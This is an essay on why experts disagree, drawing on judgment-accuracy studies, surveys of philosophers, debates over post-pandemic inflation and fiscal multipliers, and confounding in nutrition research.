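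*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) covers 31 such studies with 1,055 participants. Accuracy was 0.96 for weather forecasters predicting temperature, 0.71 to 0.74 for precipitation and 0.43 for hail. It was only 0.12 for professional analysts predicting the returns on securities. Accuracy was also 0.12 in a study where 30 psychologists and psychiatrists used case material on 40 male patients to predict which of them would become violent in the week after admission. Fourteen students given the same kind of material reached 0.24. In another study, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings were not correlated with how long the patients lived.

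Feedback can improve a judge's knowledge and consistency, but it cannot make the same cues predict the outcome any better. This complicates the view that experts disagree because they lack feedback, since stock analysts already get it constantly. More feedback or more intelligence would not help them much without new cues.

The judges are responsible for some of the errors, though. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judges, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, with statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the humans were more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to use personality test profiles to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how each clinician weighted the test's 11 scales and applied those weights to new patients.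 The resulting formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Unlike a formula, a clinician often gives different answers for the same profile.

Kahneman and Klein do not accept that such results show "cognitive ineptitude", because the formulas were often wrong too and the clinicians had not overlooked any strong cues. That is a fair defence of the clinicians' reasoning, but inconsistency is still a human limitation, and it reduces accuracy most when cues are weak. It is a different limitation from the one van Inwagen had in mind. Goldberg's result does not imply that a more intelligent clinician would be more consistent.

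Talent also affects how much people learn from the same opportunities. According to Waters and Gobet, practice alone does not make someone an expert in chess or music. Larrick and Feiler say expertise usually takes around 10,000 hours of practice, but some chess players have become grandmasters after only 3,000.

To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to give all participants the same task and randomly choose which of them get feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues left out studies in which judges received feedback during the task, because they wanted to match ordinary working conditions, where managers and doctors seldom find out whether they were right. Their figures therefore show how much accuracy varies between tasks, but not how much of that variation better feedback would remove.

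### Do accurate experts agree?

In *What does it mean when experts disagree?*, Shanteau observes that decision researchers often seem perplexed by large and consistent disagreements between experts, though people have historically regarded disagreement as necessary. How much disagreement to expect depends partly on how accurate the experts are. If two experts' judgements both have a correlation of r with the outcome, the correlation between the two experts cannot be lower than 2r² − 1. If their judgements have nothing in common beyond that link to the outcome, the correlation between them will be r². Applied to three of the accuracy figures from Kaufmann and colleagues, these formulas give:

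| Task | Accuracy (r) | Lowest possible agreement (2r² − 1) | Agreement from accuracy alone (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting temperature | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Forecasting hail | 0.43 | −0.63 | 0.18 |
| Predicting security returns | 0.12 | −0.97 | 0.01 |

Good feedback and valid cues make experts accurate, and very accurate experts have to agree. These studies support the step from accuracy to agreement better than any other part of the missing-feedback explanation. Advertising forecasts fit the pattern. Staff who predicted how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell had an accuracy of 0.75, which alone should produce an agreement of about 0.56. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports an average correlation of 0.60 between judges on a very similar task.

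Inaccurate experts don't necessarily disagree. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. To reach a correlation of 0.9 through accuracy alone, experts would need an accuracy of about 0.95, close to that of the temperature forecasts. More likely, many of these experts agree because they trained in the same methods and look at the same figures.

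*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined panels of experts who had estimated quantities whose true values could be checked, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Greater expertise can even reduce agreement. In a 1991 study cited in *An introduction to the second edition of the Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, expert auditors' assessments differed more from each other than those of less experienced auditors. The less experienced auditors may all have been following the same textbook rules.

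Researchers also need feedback to measure how well experts judge. They can score a hail forecast because they find out whether it hailed, but where no outcome is available, they may have to treat another expert's opinion as the right answer. In one of the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues include, 13 physicians judged the severity of congestive heart failure with an "accuracy" of 0.62, but that figure measures agreement with a single physician, whose judgement was the standard. On the questions where feedback is worst, it can be impossible to tell whether experts judge poorly or judge well but disagree with the one chosen as the standard.

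Most of this research is also about quick judgements of individual cases, such as a patient, a fire or a share price. The nurses who could detect infections in newborn babies could not at first describe how they did it. Van Inwagen and Lewis could state their reasons and examine each other's arguments step by step, and they had no long series of similar cases from which to develop an intuition. Mathematicians, who are on Shanteau's list of good performers, also work by explicit argument, and they can settle whether a theorem is true by checking a proof. Philosophers check each other's arguments too, so something else must explain why they agree less often.

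## Is philosophy short of decisive arguments or short of ability?

Philosophers can usually agree on whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they agree much less often on whether the conclusion is true. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers argues that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on philosophy's big questions, such as whether we have free will, how the mind relates to the body and what the fundamental principles of morality are. By "large" he means as large as the convergence on the big questions of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period.

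Chalmers's thesis allows for other kinds of progress. Philosophers have invented new views, improved old ones and worked out what each view implies. Some may have found the right answers without persuading their colleagues. He complains that philosophers have not come to agree on the right answers as a community, which scientists often do.

### How much do philosophers disagree?

Chalmers and David Bourget ran the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. In 2009, 931 philosophers from 99 mostly leading departments answered 30 questions. On 23 of them, the most popular answer had less than 60% support. Only one answer, that there is a world outside our minds and we can know about it, had more than 80%. In 2020 Chalmers and Bourget repeated these questions, added 70 more and invited a much wider group, of whom 1,785 took part.

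| Most popular answer | Leading departments, 2009 | Leading departments, 2020 | All respondents, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is an external world, and we can know about it | 81.6% | 83.2% | 78.6% |
| There is no god | 72.8% | 74.2% | 66.4% |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59.1% | 62.8% | 58.3% |
| The mind is physical | 56.5% | 57.4% | 50.4% |
| There are moral facts | 56.4% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

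Opinion in the leading departments barely changed in eleven years. On the scale introduced earlier, where 0 is the agreement that coin tosses would produce and 1 is unanimity, agreement about God rose from 0.44 to 0.51 and agreement about whether the mind is physical rose from 0.12 to 0.14. These figures leave out people who took neither side. *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, by Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, found no large convergence on any question among the philosophers who answered both surveys.

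The survey has weaknesses. Only 47% of the philosophers invited in 2009 took part, and only 27% of those invited from leading departments did in 2020. Bourget and Chalmers concede in *Editors' thoughts* that the answer options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive, so some respondents with similar views may have picked different answers. The eleven years between the two surveys is also a short time in philosophy.

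For a longer period, Chalmers compares two lists from the early twentieth century. In 1900 David Hilbert published 23 problems for mathematicians to work on. By 2014 they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and they have come close on almost none. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hilbert was setting tasks for specialists, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that philosophers had already failed to settle for centuries. Even so, Hilbert could not have known that so many of his problems would be solved, and the difference in outcome is very large.

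Some philosophers think Chalmers exaggerates the disagreement. According to Dellsén and colleagues, Daniel Stoljar, Bryan Frances and Herman Cappelen doubt that the 2009 survey is representative, and Stoljar and Frances stress how much philosophers agree about other questions. Stoljar also argues that philosophers have solved many of their old problems and then given the old names to new ones. He says there have been several mind-body problems, and that philosophers agree on how to solve at least some of them. If he is right, a survey about current problems will miss most of the agreement, but his claim is hard to check because someone would have to decide when a question from 1812 is the same as a question from today. Cappelen adds that economists have no more consensus on their big questions than philosophers do, which would make the disagreement in philosophy less unusual, though no smaller.

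Dellsén and colleagues object instead that disagreement does not prevent progress. Suppose everyone in a field accepts a theory that is far from the truth, and half of them then switch to a better one. The field has lost its consensus, but its members are on average nearer the truth. This seems right, and if so, philosophy may have progressed more than the survey suggests. But Dellsén and colleagues also accept that when experts disagree, we often cannot tell which changes were improvements. Philosophers in that position lack feedback about their progress.

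Agreement might not supply that feedback either. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, starts from a theorem that Condorcet proved in 1785. If people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 people, the majority is right about 84% of the time if each person has a 55% chance of being right, but only about 16% of the time if each has a 45% chance. Smith argues that we have no good reason to put philosophers above 50% on most questions, because people tend to defend whatever they believed at the start, and nobody can check how many philosophers started with the truth.

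In *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, Helton (2022) asks whether an ideal community of philosophers would agree at all. Helton imagines a large community whose members have shared the same basic answers for a very long time, and finds it natural to suspect that something has gone wrong with them. Helton concludes that either such agreement is a sign of a defect, or our present methods are too poor to ever produce philosophical knowledge. In the second case, philosophers are like people who lived before science, and they need a method most of all.

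### Arguments with premises that people can reject

Chalmers's first explanation for the lack of convergence is premise deniability, which means that philosophical arguments nearly always have a premise that opponents can reject at little cost. An argument about zombies, of which Chalmers himself is the best-known defender, shows how this works. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature physically identical to a human being but with no conscious experience. The argument goes:

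1. We can conceive of zombies without contradiction.
2. If we can conceive of something without contradiction, it is possible.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is something over and above the physical.
4. So consciousness is something over and above the physical.

The surprising conclusion follows from the premises, but someone who believes that the mind is physical can reject the conclusion and infer that one of the premises is false. In the 2020 survey, 16% of respondents said that zombies are inconceivable, which denies the first premise. Another 36% said that zombies are conceivable but not possible, which denies the second. Only 24% accepted that zombies are possible.

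Neither premise is very hard to deny. Those who reject the second can point out that people once easily conceived of water that was not H₂O, although on a widely held view water must be H₂O. Defenders of the argument have a reply, and their opponents have an answer to it. Both sides end up with more careful positions, and neither has to give up. Chalmers says that philosophical arguments typically lead to "sophisticated disagreement".

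Chalmers calls an argument decisive if the community thinks its premises and inferences can't be denied, or can't be denied without giving up a great deal. Scientists have many decisive arguments for strong conclusions, while philosophers have few. A mathematician who disliked a theorem could still reject one of the axioms behind it, and a physicist could reject an observation that many laboratories had repeated, but few colleagues would take either of them seriously.

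Most of philosophy's decisive arguments show that some theory is wrong. Chalmers's leading example is Edmund Gettier's argument that knowledge is not the same as justified true belief. Suppose you look at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. Your belief about the time is true and you have a good reason for it, but you do not seem to know what time it is. Philosophers often treat such cases as settling the matter, but 24% of those who answered the 2020 survey's question about the analysis of knowledge still favoured justified true belief. Some of them may understand "justified" in a way that excludes the stopped clock, which would let them easily escape even philosophy's standard example of a decisive argument.

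Evidence from science does not remove the difficulty. Presentists hold that only the present exists. In Einstein's theory of relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are happening now, and no observer's answer is privileged. Chalmers counts this as one of the few cases where science has put real pressure on a philosophical view. But the argument against presentism needs a further premise, such as that nothing exists beyond what the physics describes. Presentists reject that premise while accepting the experimental results, so a more accurate experiment would not change their minds. In the 2020 survey, 18% of those who answered this question were still presentists.

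Premise deniability is only a partial explanation, as Chalmers admits. It explains disagreement about conclusions by disagreement about premises, but it doesn't explain why philosophers have so few premises that nobody can comfortably reject.

### What do mathematicians have that philosophers lack?

One explanation for disagreement in philosophy is that its questions are far from any data. Chalmers thinks this comes close to restating the problem. Mathematics and some scientific theories about the distant past or the very small are also far from observation, but people working on these subjects do converge. Perhaps axioms are the data of mathematics, but then we have to explain why philosophers have no axioms.

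Mathematicians also have an accepted standard of proof. They may argue for years about whether a conjecture is true, or occasionally about whether a particular proof works, but they agree in advance on what would settle the question. Philosophers lack shared criteria of this kind, which were described earlier. Smith points out that philosophers seriously disagree about what counts as evidence, and in particular about what role intuitions should play. An intuition here is an immediate judgement about a case, such as that you do not know the time when you look at a stopped clock.

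In the 2020 survey, philosophers disagreed about which methods are the most useful or important. Philosophy based on intuitions was accepted by 50% of respondents and rejected by 29%. Experimental philosophy, which studies people's philosophical judgements empirically, was accepted by 33% and rejected by 36%. Respondents also disagreed about whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. On that question, 70% said yes and 19% said no, so most reject something close to the Uniqueness Thesis.

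These figures are useful because they show that criteria are missing without relying on the disputes about free will or the mind that this lack is supposed to explain. They do not fully avoid the circularity, because which methods are good is itself a philosophical question, and someone who blames limited ability can ask why philosophers have not been clever enough to answer it.

The most popular explanation among philosophers is selection, meaning that settled questions leave philosophy for new fields, which have included physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics. Chalmers agrees that this happens but thinks it explains too little. A hospital that discharges patients as soon as they recover will always be full of sick people, but that does not explain why a particular patient is still ill. Similarly, selection does not explain why the mind-body problem has gone unsolved for so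 long. The new fields have also not answered many of the questions philosophers most wanted to answer. Psychologists have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it is related to the body, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about meaning.

The way questions leave philosophy does hint at what ends philosophical disputes. According to Chalmers, questions left when people developed tools for answering them more precisely and decisively. His account doesn't require the founders of physics or experimental psychology to have been more intelligent than the philosophers before them. This favours the missing-feedback explanation, although inventing the tools took able people.

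Other explanations account for only some of the disagreement. If there are no moral facts, philosophers have nothing to converge on in ethics, but they also disagree about whether there are moral facts, which would still be a real question. Some disputes are verbal, but philosophers often still disagree after they clarify their terms.

Social pressures also matter. Smith mentions G. A. Cohen's observation that most of his generation at Oxford accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most of those trained at Harvard did not. W. V. Quine, the distinction's most famous critic, taught at Harvard. It is hard to believe that they all weighed the arguments independently. Philosophers also need to say something original to get published, which gives them a reason to disagree. But scientists also have influential teachers and need original results. Chalmers doubts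 that such pressures alone could explain why biologists completed the human genome project while philosophers are still arguing about the mind. He suggests that social pressures may have more effect in philosophy because philosophers have so little data to counter them.

The remaining explanations concern the human mind. Perhaps evolution did not make us good at philosophy, because our ancestors gained nothing from it. But they gained nothing from abstract mathematics either, so this explanation would need a specific weakness that affects philosophy but not mathematics.

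### Are the questions too hard for human beings?

Van Inwagen gave an argument for the limited-ability explanation in his 1993 textbook *Metaphysics*. He asks readers to pretend that IQ tests measure the abilities a metaphysician needs, which he does not believe. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A species with a mean IQ of 60 could not solve the problems of metaphysics.
2. A species with a mean IQ of 160 would be better placed to solve them than we are.
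3. So there is some level of ability that a species needs, and it is above 60.
4. We have no reason to think that this level is 90 or 95, just below our own average, rather than 130, 170 or 250.
5. So we should not be surprised if the problems are beyond us.

The first two premises are plausible, and van Inwagen concludes only that failure would be unsurprising. Chalmers discusses a stronger version, in which our lack of progress shows that we are not far above the required level of ability, and it would be a coincidence if we were only just above it, so we are probably below it.

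Chalmers replies that science and mathematics already contain many questions that humans are just barely able to answer. A species with a mean IQ of 60 could not have discovered quantum mechanics either. Someone in 1500, after centuries of slow progress in physics, could have used the same argument to conclude wrongly that physics was beyond human beings. There may be a level of intelligence at which a species can answer a huge range of questions over time, and we may be at it. Chalmers does not claim to know whether philosophical questions fall within that range, but his reply removes the reason for thinking that they probably do not.

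The argument also relies on averages, but discoveries usually depend on a few people. If IQ scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 30,000 scores above 160, or roughly 250,000 people alive today. If solving a problem in metaphysics required an IQ of 160, many people would qualify. Van Inwagen would have to claim that the problem requires more intelligence than nearly anyone has, or add that other philosophers fail to recognise a correct solution. They may well fail to recognise one, because a philosopher who has found the right answer may have nothing to show that is as convincing as a chess grandmaster's moves.

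Colin McGinn holds that the human mind is "cognitively closed" to certain problems, including consciousness, free will and the self, a view that does not depend on a scale of intelligence. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) identifies three conditions in his account: the obstacle must lie in the mind itself, it must exclude the answer in principle, and it must do so completely. A dog's inability to understand electrons qualifies, since we live in the same world as the dog and understand them. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe is instead a case of missing feedback, because any creature in our position would have the same difficulty.

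McGinn also suggests how the obstacle works. He thinks we understand things by breaking them into simple parts and finding laws for how the parts combine. This method works for chemistry and geometry, but conscious experience does not seem to be made of parts of the brain the way a wall is made of bricks. If our minds have no other method, we will never understand how the brain produces consciousness, even though the explanation involves nothing supernatural and a different kind of mind might find it easy. Greater intelligence of the human kind would not help on this view, but it might if van Inwagen's argument is right.

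Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. One is having a true theory of something, and the other is feeling that the theory makes sense. McGinn's evidence is mostly about the feeling. He describes how bewildering it is that grey matter gives rise to experience, and infers that we cannot find the true theory. But in quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two positions at once. Physicists can describe this with equations and predict what will happen, though perhaps nobody can picture it. Earlier generations found it just as absurd that the earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space. So even if we could never find the true theory of consciousness intuitive, scientists might still discover it and have good reason to accept it.

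This is a good objection to McGinn's argument, though Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that it does not prove his conclusion false. It also depends on good feedback, which philosophers often lack. Physicists accepted quantum mechanics despite its strangeness because its predictions kept coming true. With only the equations and their own sense of what was plausible, they might well have rejected it. Philosophers who reject a theory of free will because it seems absurd usually have no experiment that could show that they are wrong. Good feedback can make up for a limitation of the mind by letting people accept truths that they cannot grasp intuitively.

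Limited ability might also explain why philosophers have so few decisive arguments. Chalmers suspects that an ideal reasoner who knew all the fundamental facts about the natural world could also answer philosophical questions, and that in many of the hardest cases we fail because our reasoning is imperfect. Such a reasoner might find premises that nobody has thought of yet and that no one could sensibly deny. If Chalmers is right, philosophers lack decisive arguments because they lack ability, at least compared with an ideal reasoner. Even then, they might not need to become more intelligent, since new methods and concepts might be enough.

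### Do the ablest philosophers agree?

Chalmers remarks that the most able philosophers, by any reasonably neutral measure of ability, seem to disagree on the big questions about as much as philosophers in general, but he gives no figures. The 2020 survey allows a rough check if we use employment in a leading department as a proxy for ability. Philosophers in those departments agreed more about God (74% were atheists, compared with 66% of all respondents) and about whether the mind is physical, but not about whether there are moral facts.

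Even these small differences may not be due to ability. A department's rank mostly reflects its reputation, and the leading departments had more philosophers from Britain and more who work in the analytic tradition. People also choose their surroundings partly because of their views. Among respondents who took a side, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in a god, compared with 17% of everyone else. Many of these specialists probably entered the field because they already believed, though they may also know the arguments best.

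If Chalmers's impression is correct, differences in ability among philosophers probably do not explain their disputes. The answers could still be out of reach for everyone, as van Inwagen and McGinn think.

Scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American universities have used to select graduate students, do not support the idea that philosophy attracts less able people than the sciences do. The American Philosophical Association (2014) compared the scores of people who took the test between 2011 and 2014 by the subject they planned to study. Those who chose philosophy came first in verbal reasoning and analytical writing, and 19th in quantitative reasoning. The table gives average scores by field, from the test-preparation company Magoosh, and averages for everyone who took the test between July 2021 and June 2024, from ETS, which runs the test.

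| Intended field | Verbal | Quantitative | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 160 | 154 | 4.3 |
| Political science | 157 | 153 | 4.3 |
| English | 157 | 149 | 4.2 |
| Economics | 154 | 161 | 3.8 |
| Psychology | 152 | 149 | 3.9 |
| All test takers | 151 | 158 | 3.4 |

The philosophers' verbal average is about one standard deviation above that of all test takers, while their quantitative average is about a third of a standard deviation below. The comparison is approximate because the figures for each field and the overall figures may cover different people.

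Differences in mathematical ability may not explain why physicists agree more than philosophers do. Prospective physical scientists score higher than prospective philosophers on the quantitative section of the GRE, and in 2023–24 they had the highest combined verbal and quantitative average of any broad field, according to BestColleges. But prospective economists also score well above prospective philosophers on the quantitative section, and if Cappelen is right, economists have no more consensus on their big questions than philosophers do.

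These scores do not show that studying philosophy makes people more able, because they come only from people who finished or nearly finished a degree and chose to apply for graduate study in philosophy. Few of these applicants become professional philosophers, and those who do are probably abler than the average applicant and more similar to one another in ability. That makes the effect of ability hard to detect within the profession, just as it would be hard to find out whether height helps in basketball by studying only professional players. The GRE also measures skill at short problems with known answers, which may not be the skill van Inwagen had in mind.

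Comparing two problems that the same person worked on avoids most of these difficulties, and David Lewis provides a good example. Lewis gave a formal argument that the probability of a statement such as "if it rains, the match will be cancelled" cannot always equal the probability that the match will be cancelled given that it rains. Chalmers lists this result among the smaller claims on which philosophers have largely converged. Lewis had the same ability when he worked on free will, but there his argument relied on premises that others could deny, and he could not persuade van Inwagen. This favours the missing-feedback explanation, but the two tasks were not equally hard. Lewis only had to show that a theory about probability fails, whereas a philosopher who wants to explain free will has to find a theory that succeeds.

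## What feedback is missing in macroeconomics and nutrition?

Economists and nutrition scientists have far more data than philosophers. Governments publish inflation and unemployment figures every month, and researchers have tracked the diets and deaths of hundreds of thousands of people. Yet economists still argue about what government spending does to an economy, and nutrition scientists still argue about whether red meat shortens lives. Both fields have few clean tests, because researchers can seldom change one thing and keep everything else the same.

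### Why economists learn so little from policy

Macroeconomics is the study of whole economies. *Identification in Macroeconomics* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2017) points out that many of the field's main questions are the same as they were 80 years ago, including how interest rates and government spending affect output. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of identification, which means separating the effect of one cause from that of everything else that changed at the same time.

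In 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut interest rates sharply because house prices were collapsing and a severe downturn was coming. Output then fell, so someone who looked only at rates and output might conclude that cutting rates shrinks the economy. The Fed employs hundreds of economists to help it respond to such news, and the better they do their job, the harder it is to separate the effect of a rate change from the effect of the news that prompted it.

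A little algebra shows how misleading the data can be. Suppose the economy would grow by s if interest rates stayed the same, and each point added to rates lowers growth by b points. If r is the change in rates, growth is y = s − br. Now suppose the Fed raises rates by a points for every point of s, so that s = r/a. Then

y = (1/a − b) r

If b = 1 and a = 0.5, this becomes y = r. In the data, growth is a point higher when rates are a point higher, even though raising rates by a point lowers growth by a point. Someone who concluded from the data that raising rates increases growth would be wrong, and another century of the same data would not correct the mistake. To measure the effect, economists need cases where rates changed for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy.

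Such cases are rare and often have problems of their own. To estimate the fiscal multiplier, the amount by which output rises for each extra dollar of government spending, Robert Barro and Charles Redlick used military spending, because the United States entered the world wars for reasons other than a recession or a boom. They estimated a multiplier of 0.6 to 0.7. But patriotism probably made people work more during the wars, while rationing limited what they could buy, and economists disagree about which effect was larger. When Barro and Redlick used only data from after the Korean War, their estimate was too imprecise to rule out any remotely plausible value.

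According to Nakamura and Steinsson, most of the more credible US estimates of the multiplier lie between 0.5 and 1.0, and both of the main rival theories are consistent with that range. Neoclassical theories imply that the multiplier is always small, while New Keynesian theories, in which prices adjust slowly, allow it to be much larger when interest rates are stuck near zero, as they often are in a deep recession. Governments mostly consider stimulus in deep recessions, where the theories disagree and the evidence is thinnest.

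Economists can get more data by comparing regions. When the US government builds up its military, it spends much more in California than in Illinois. Nakamura and Steinsson found that California's output then rises by about $1.50 relative to Illinois's for each extra dollar spent there, which is more than the textbook versions of both theories predict. But this isn't the national multiplier, because comparing two states leaves out anything that affects both equally, such as higher federal taxes.

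Economists can get different answers even from the same data. In *We just estimated twenty million fiscal multipliers*, Čapek and Crespo Cuaresma (2020) ran a standard kind of model on European data in a huge number of ways. Many choices that seem harmless, such as how to define spending and taxes, significantly affected the estimated fiscal multiplier.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The inflation that followed the Covid pandemic gave economists an unusually good chance to test their views. *What caused the U.S. pandemic-era inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2023) lists US spending packages of $2.2 trillion and $0.9 trillion in 2020 and $1.9 trillion in March 2021. Economists disagreed about the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment or some other measure of economic activity. Optimists thought the curve was flat, so extra demand would hardly raise prices. Pessimists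 feared that so much spending would make the curve steeper and lead people to expect high inflation.

In June 2021 the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists whether US policy posed a serious risk of prolonged higher inflation. Weighted by their confidence, 33% agreed, 36% were uncertain and 30% disagreed. When the panel answered the same question later that year, prices were rising at their fastest pace for three decades and only 9% disagreed, according to the PhD Consensus Survey. By then the economists had more data but were no more intelligent. Inflation reached 7.25% in June 2022, up from 1.66% when the pandemic began, according to Lansing of the San Francisco Fed.

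By then economists were arguing about how much unemployment it would take to bring inflation down. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who had warned about inflation early, said it would take five years of unemployment above 5%, or one year at 10% (Fortune, 2022). Unemployment was 3.6% at the time. That September, Olivier Blanchard expected that the Fed would have to raise unemployment to 6%, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs thought firms could cut job openings instead of jobs (Fortune, 2022). When the Fed governor Christopher Waller and his colleague Andrew Figura defended the more hopeful view, Blanchard and Summers accused them of "misleading conclusions, errors, and factual mistakes" (Treasury & Risk, 2022).

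In *Revisiting the Phillips and Beveridge Curves*, Benigno and Eggertsson tried to explain why prominent economists using similar methods had reached opposite conclusions. They found that the standard models are highly sensitive to one number, which describes how hiring depends on the number of unemployed people. Economists have never agreed on its value. This was an unusually precise source of disagreement, but data from earlier recessions hadn't resolved it.

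The flat Phillips curve also misled people about both the rise and the fall of inflation. In 2021 it led them to expect little inflation, and a year later to expect that lowering inflation would require a large rise in unemployment, because on a flat curve unemployment barely affects inflation. Benigno and Eggertsson calculate that on one leading estimate, cutting inflation by 4.2 points would require unemployment to rise by 12.2 points.

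In fact, unemployment hardly rose. It was 3.4% in January 2023, the lowest since 1969, while price increases were slowing (Fortune, 2023). By August 2025 inflation was down to 2.74%. This is about as close to a decisive test as macroeconomists usually get, because both sides had published numerical predictions in advance and one side's were much more accurate.

### Did the outcome change anyone's mind?

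The evidence changed minds about what would happen. In February 2023 Summers said he was encouraged and that a soft landing (lower inflation without a recession) looked more likely, though he still thought getting inflation back to the Fed's target might be hard. Blanchard and Ben Bernanke concluded that each side had been partly right, because inflation was serious, as the pessimists had warned, but did not come mainly from the labour market.

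In one of the more candid responses, *A retrospective look at inflation*, an economist at the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute graded his own predictions. He said he was "unambiguously wrong" to expect a short, narrow burst of inflation, though he attributed much of this error to the Omicron wave and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He said he was "unambiguously right" that higher unemployment was unnecessary, and he still thought economists had exaggerated the role of an overheating economy. In *At Every Moment Either Larry Summers or I Am Right*, DeLong (2025) judged that events had caught both camps by surprise, first those who expected inflation to be small and brief, then those who expected it to last.

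Economists agreed that inflation had surged but disagreed about the cause. In Bernanke and Blanchard's (2025) model, most of the surge came from shocks to prices, such as those of commodities, rather than from tight labour markets. *The Drivers of Post-Pandemic Inflation* (Giannone and Primiceri, 2024) found that it came mainly from unexpectedly strong demand. Benigno and Eggertsson attribute about two-thirds to demand and one-third to supply. An analysis published by the World Economic Forum (2022) attributed 60% of inflation in 2019–21 to a jump in demand for goods and 40% to supply problems that magnified its effect.

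Some of this disagreement may have no answer, because the causes interacted. Benigno and Eggertsson argue that shortages of supply have a large effect on inflation only once demand has made workers scarce. Suppose, purely for illustration, that inflation would have been as follows:

| | No supply problems | Supply problems |
|---|---|---|
| Normal demand | 2% | 3% |
| Extra demand | 3% | 8% |

Inflation rises by 6 points when both causes are present, and removing either the extra demand or the supply problems alone would reduce that rise by 5 points. Each side can therefore correctly say that its favoured cause was necessary for five-sixths of the rise. Two economists could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the "main" cause. When the Kent Clark Center asked its panel whether global supply chains were the main driver of inflation, 15% agreed, 39% were uncertain and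 46% disagreed. One respondent, the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton, commented that he was not sure what "main" meant.

Some economists blame inflation on the government for spending too much, while others blame the Fed for not offsetting the spending with higher interest rates. Sumner (2026), in *Fiscal shocks, inflation and the Lucas Critique*, compares this to a bus that goes off a mountain road with no guardrail, where one person blames the driver, another blames the missing guardrail, and neither is obviously wrong. Reis (2026), in *Why did inflation rise and fall in 2021-24?*, thinks it is more useful to ask why policy and people's expectations let shocks raise prices so much than to list the shocks. These economists lack both a test and shared criteria for what would count as an answer.

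Economists can make progress by asking narrower questions. *Do Deficits Cause Inflation?* (Hazell and Hobler, 2025) studies the two Georgia Senate elections of January 2021, which decided whether Democrats would control the Senate and could pass a large stimulus. Investment bank reports suggested that Democrats had a 50% chance of winning both seats, and that $900 billion of stimulus would follow if they did and none otherwise. Their victory therefore raised expected stimulus by $450 billion, or 2.1% of annual output. In a short window around the vote, the forecast of prices two years ahead implied by financial markets rose by 0.39%.

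Dividing 0.39 by 2.1 gives a price rise of about 0.19% for borrowing equal to 1% of output. The stimulus of late 2020 and early 2021 was 13% of output, which implies a price rise of about 2.5%, or around a third of total inflation in 2021–22. Markets would also have reacted to news of an oil shock, but only if it had arrived in the same window.

This method is a clever way to get feedback from an event that will never happen again, but it measures forecasts rather than actual prices. It also relies heavily on one event that took place the day before the riot at the US Capitol. Finally, it assumes that a stimulus six times as large has six times the effect, which would be wrong if inflation responds more strongly once workers are scarce.

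### When macroeconomists have agreed

Nakamura and Steinsson asked prominent macroeconomists what most convinced them that monetary policy affects the real economy and not just prices. The most common answers were Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's history of the Great Depression, the disinflation under Fed chairman Paul Volcker, and a 1986 paper by Michael Mussa on exchange rates. The statistical models that have dominated research on the question were not among them.

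Many economists in the 1970s doubted that inflation was a monetary phenomenon at all. Under Volcker, the Fed raised interest rates to nearly 20%. Output fell when the Fed raised rates in 1980, recovered when it lowered them, and fell again when it raised them and kept them high. Inflation came down to about 5%. Nakamura and Steinsson write that this episode profoundly changed beliefs about whether central banks can control inflation. Oil shocks in the same years make it an imperfect test, but the policy changes were so large that other causes seem less likely to explain the result.

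Mussa's evidence is cleaner. Exchange rates between major currencies were fixed until the system broke down in early 1973. The real exchange rate between the United States and Germany, which adjusts for prices in both countries, immediately became more than four times as variable, and it is hard to think of anything else that changed so abruptly at the time.

These cases fit the missing-feedback explanation, because economists came to agree after large or sudden changes in policy gave them something like an experiment. The agreement was not complete, since a significant fraction of the economists Nakamura and Steinsson asked said something like "I know it in my bones that monetary policy has no effect on output."

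### Why it is hard to learn what food does

Nutrition scientists can run experiments, but usually not the ones they most want. To find out whether red meat causes early deaths, they would have to assign thousands of people to eat more or less of it for decades and make sure they stuck to it. Instead, researchers mostly use cohort studies, in which they ask people what they eat and track who falls ill.

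People who eat a lot of meat may differ from others in many ways, and researchers can mistake the effects of those differences for effects of meat, a problem called confounding. Suppose 20% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers die during a study, whatever they eat. If 40% of heavy meat eaters and 20% of other people smoke, then 14% of the heavy meat eaters and 12% of the others will die. The heavy meat eaters' death rate is about 17% higher, even though eating meat had no effect on it. Researchers can correct for smoking if they asked about it, but they can't correct for habits they didn't record.

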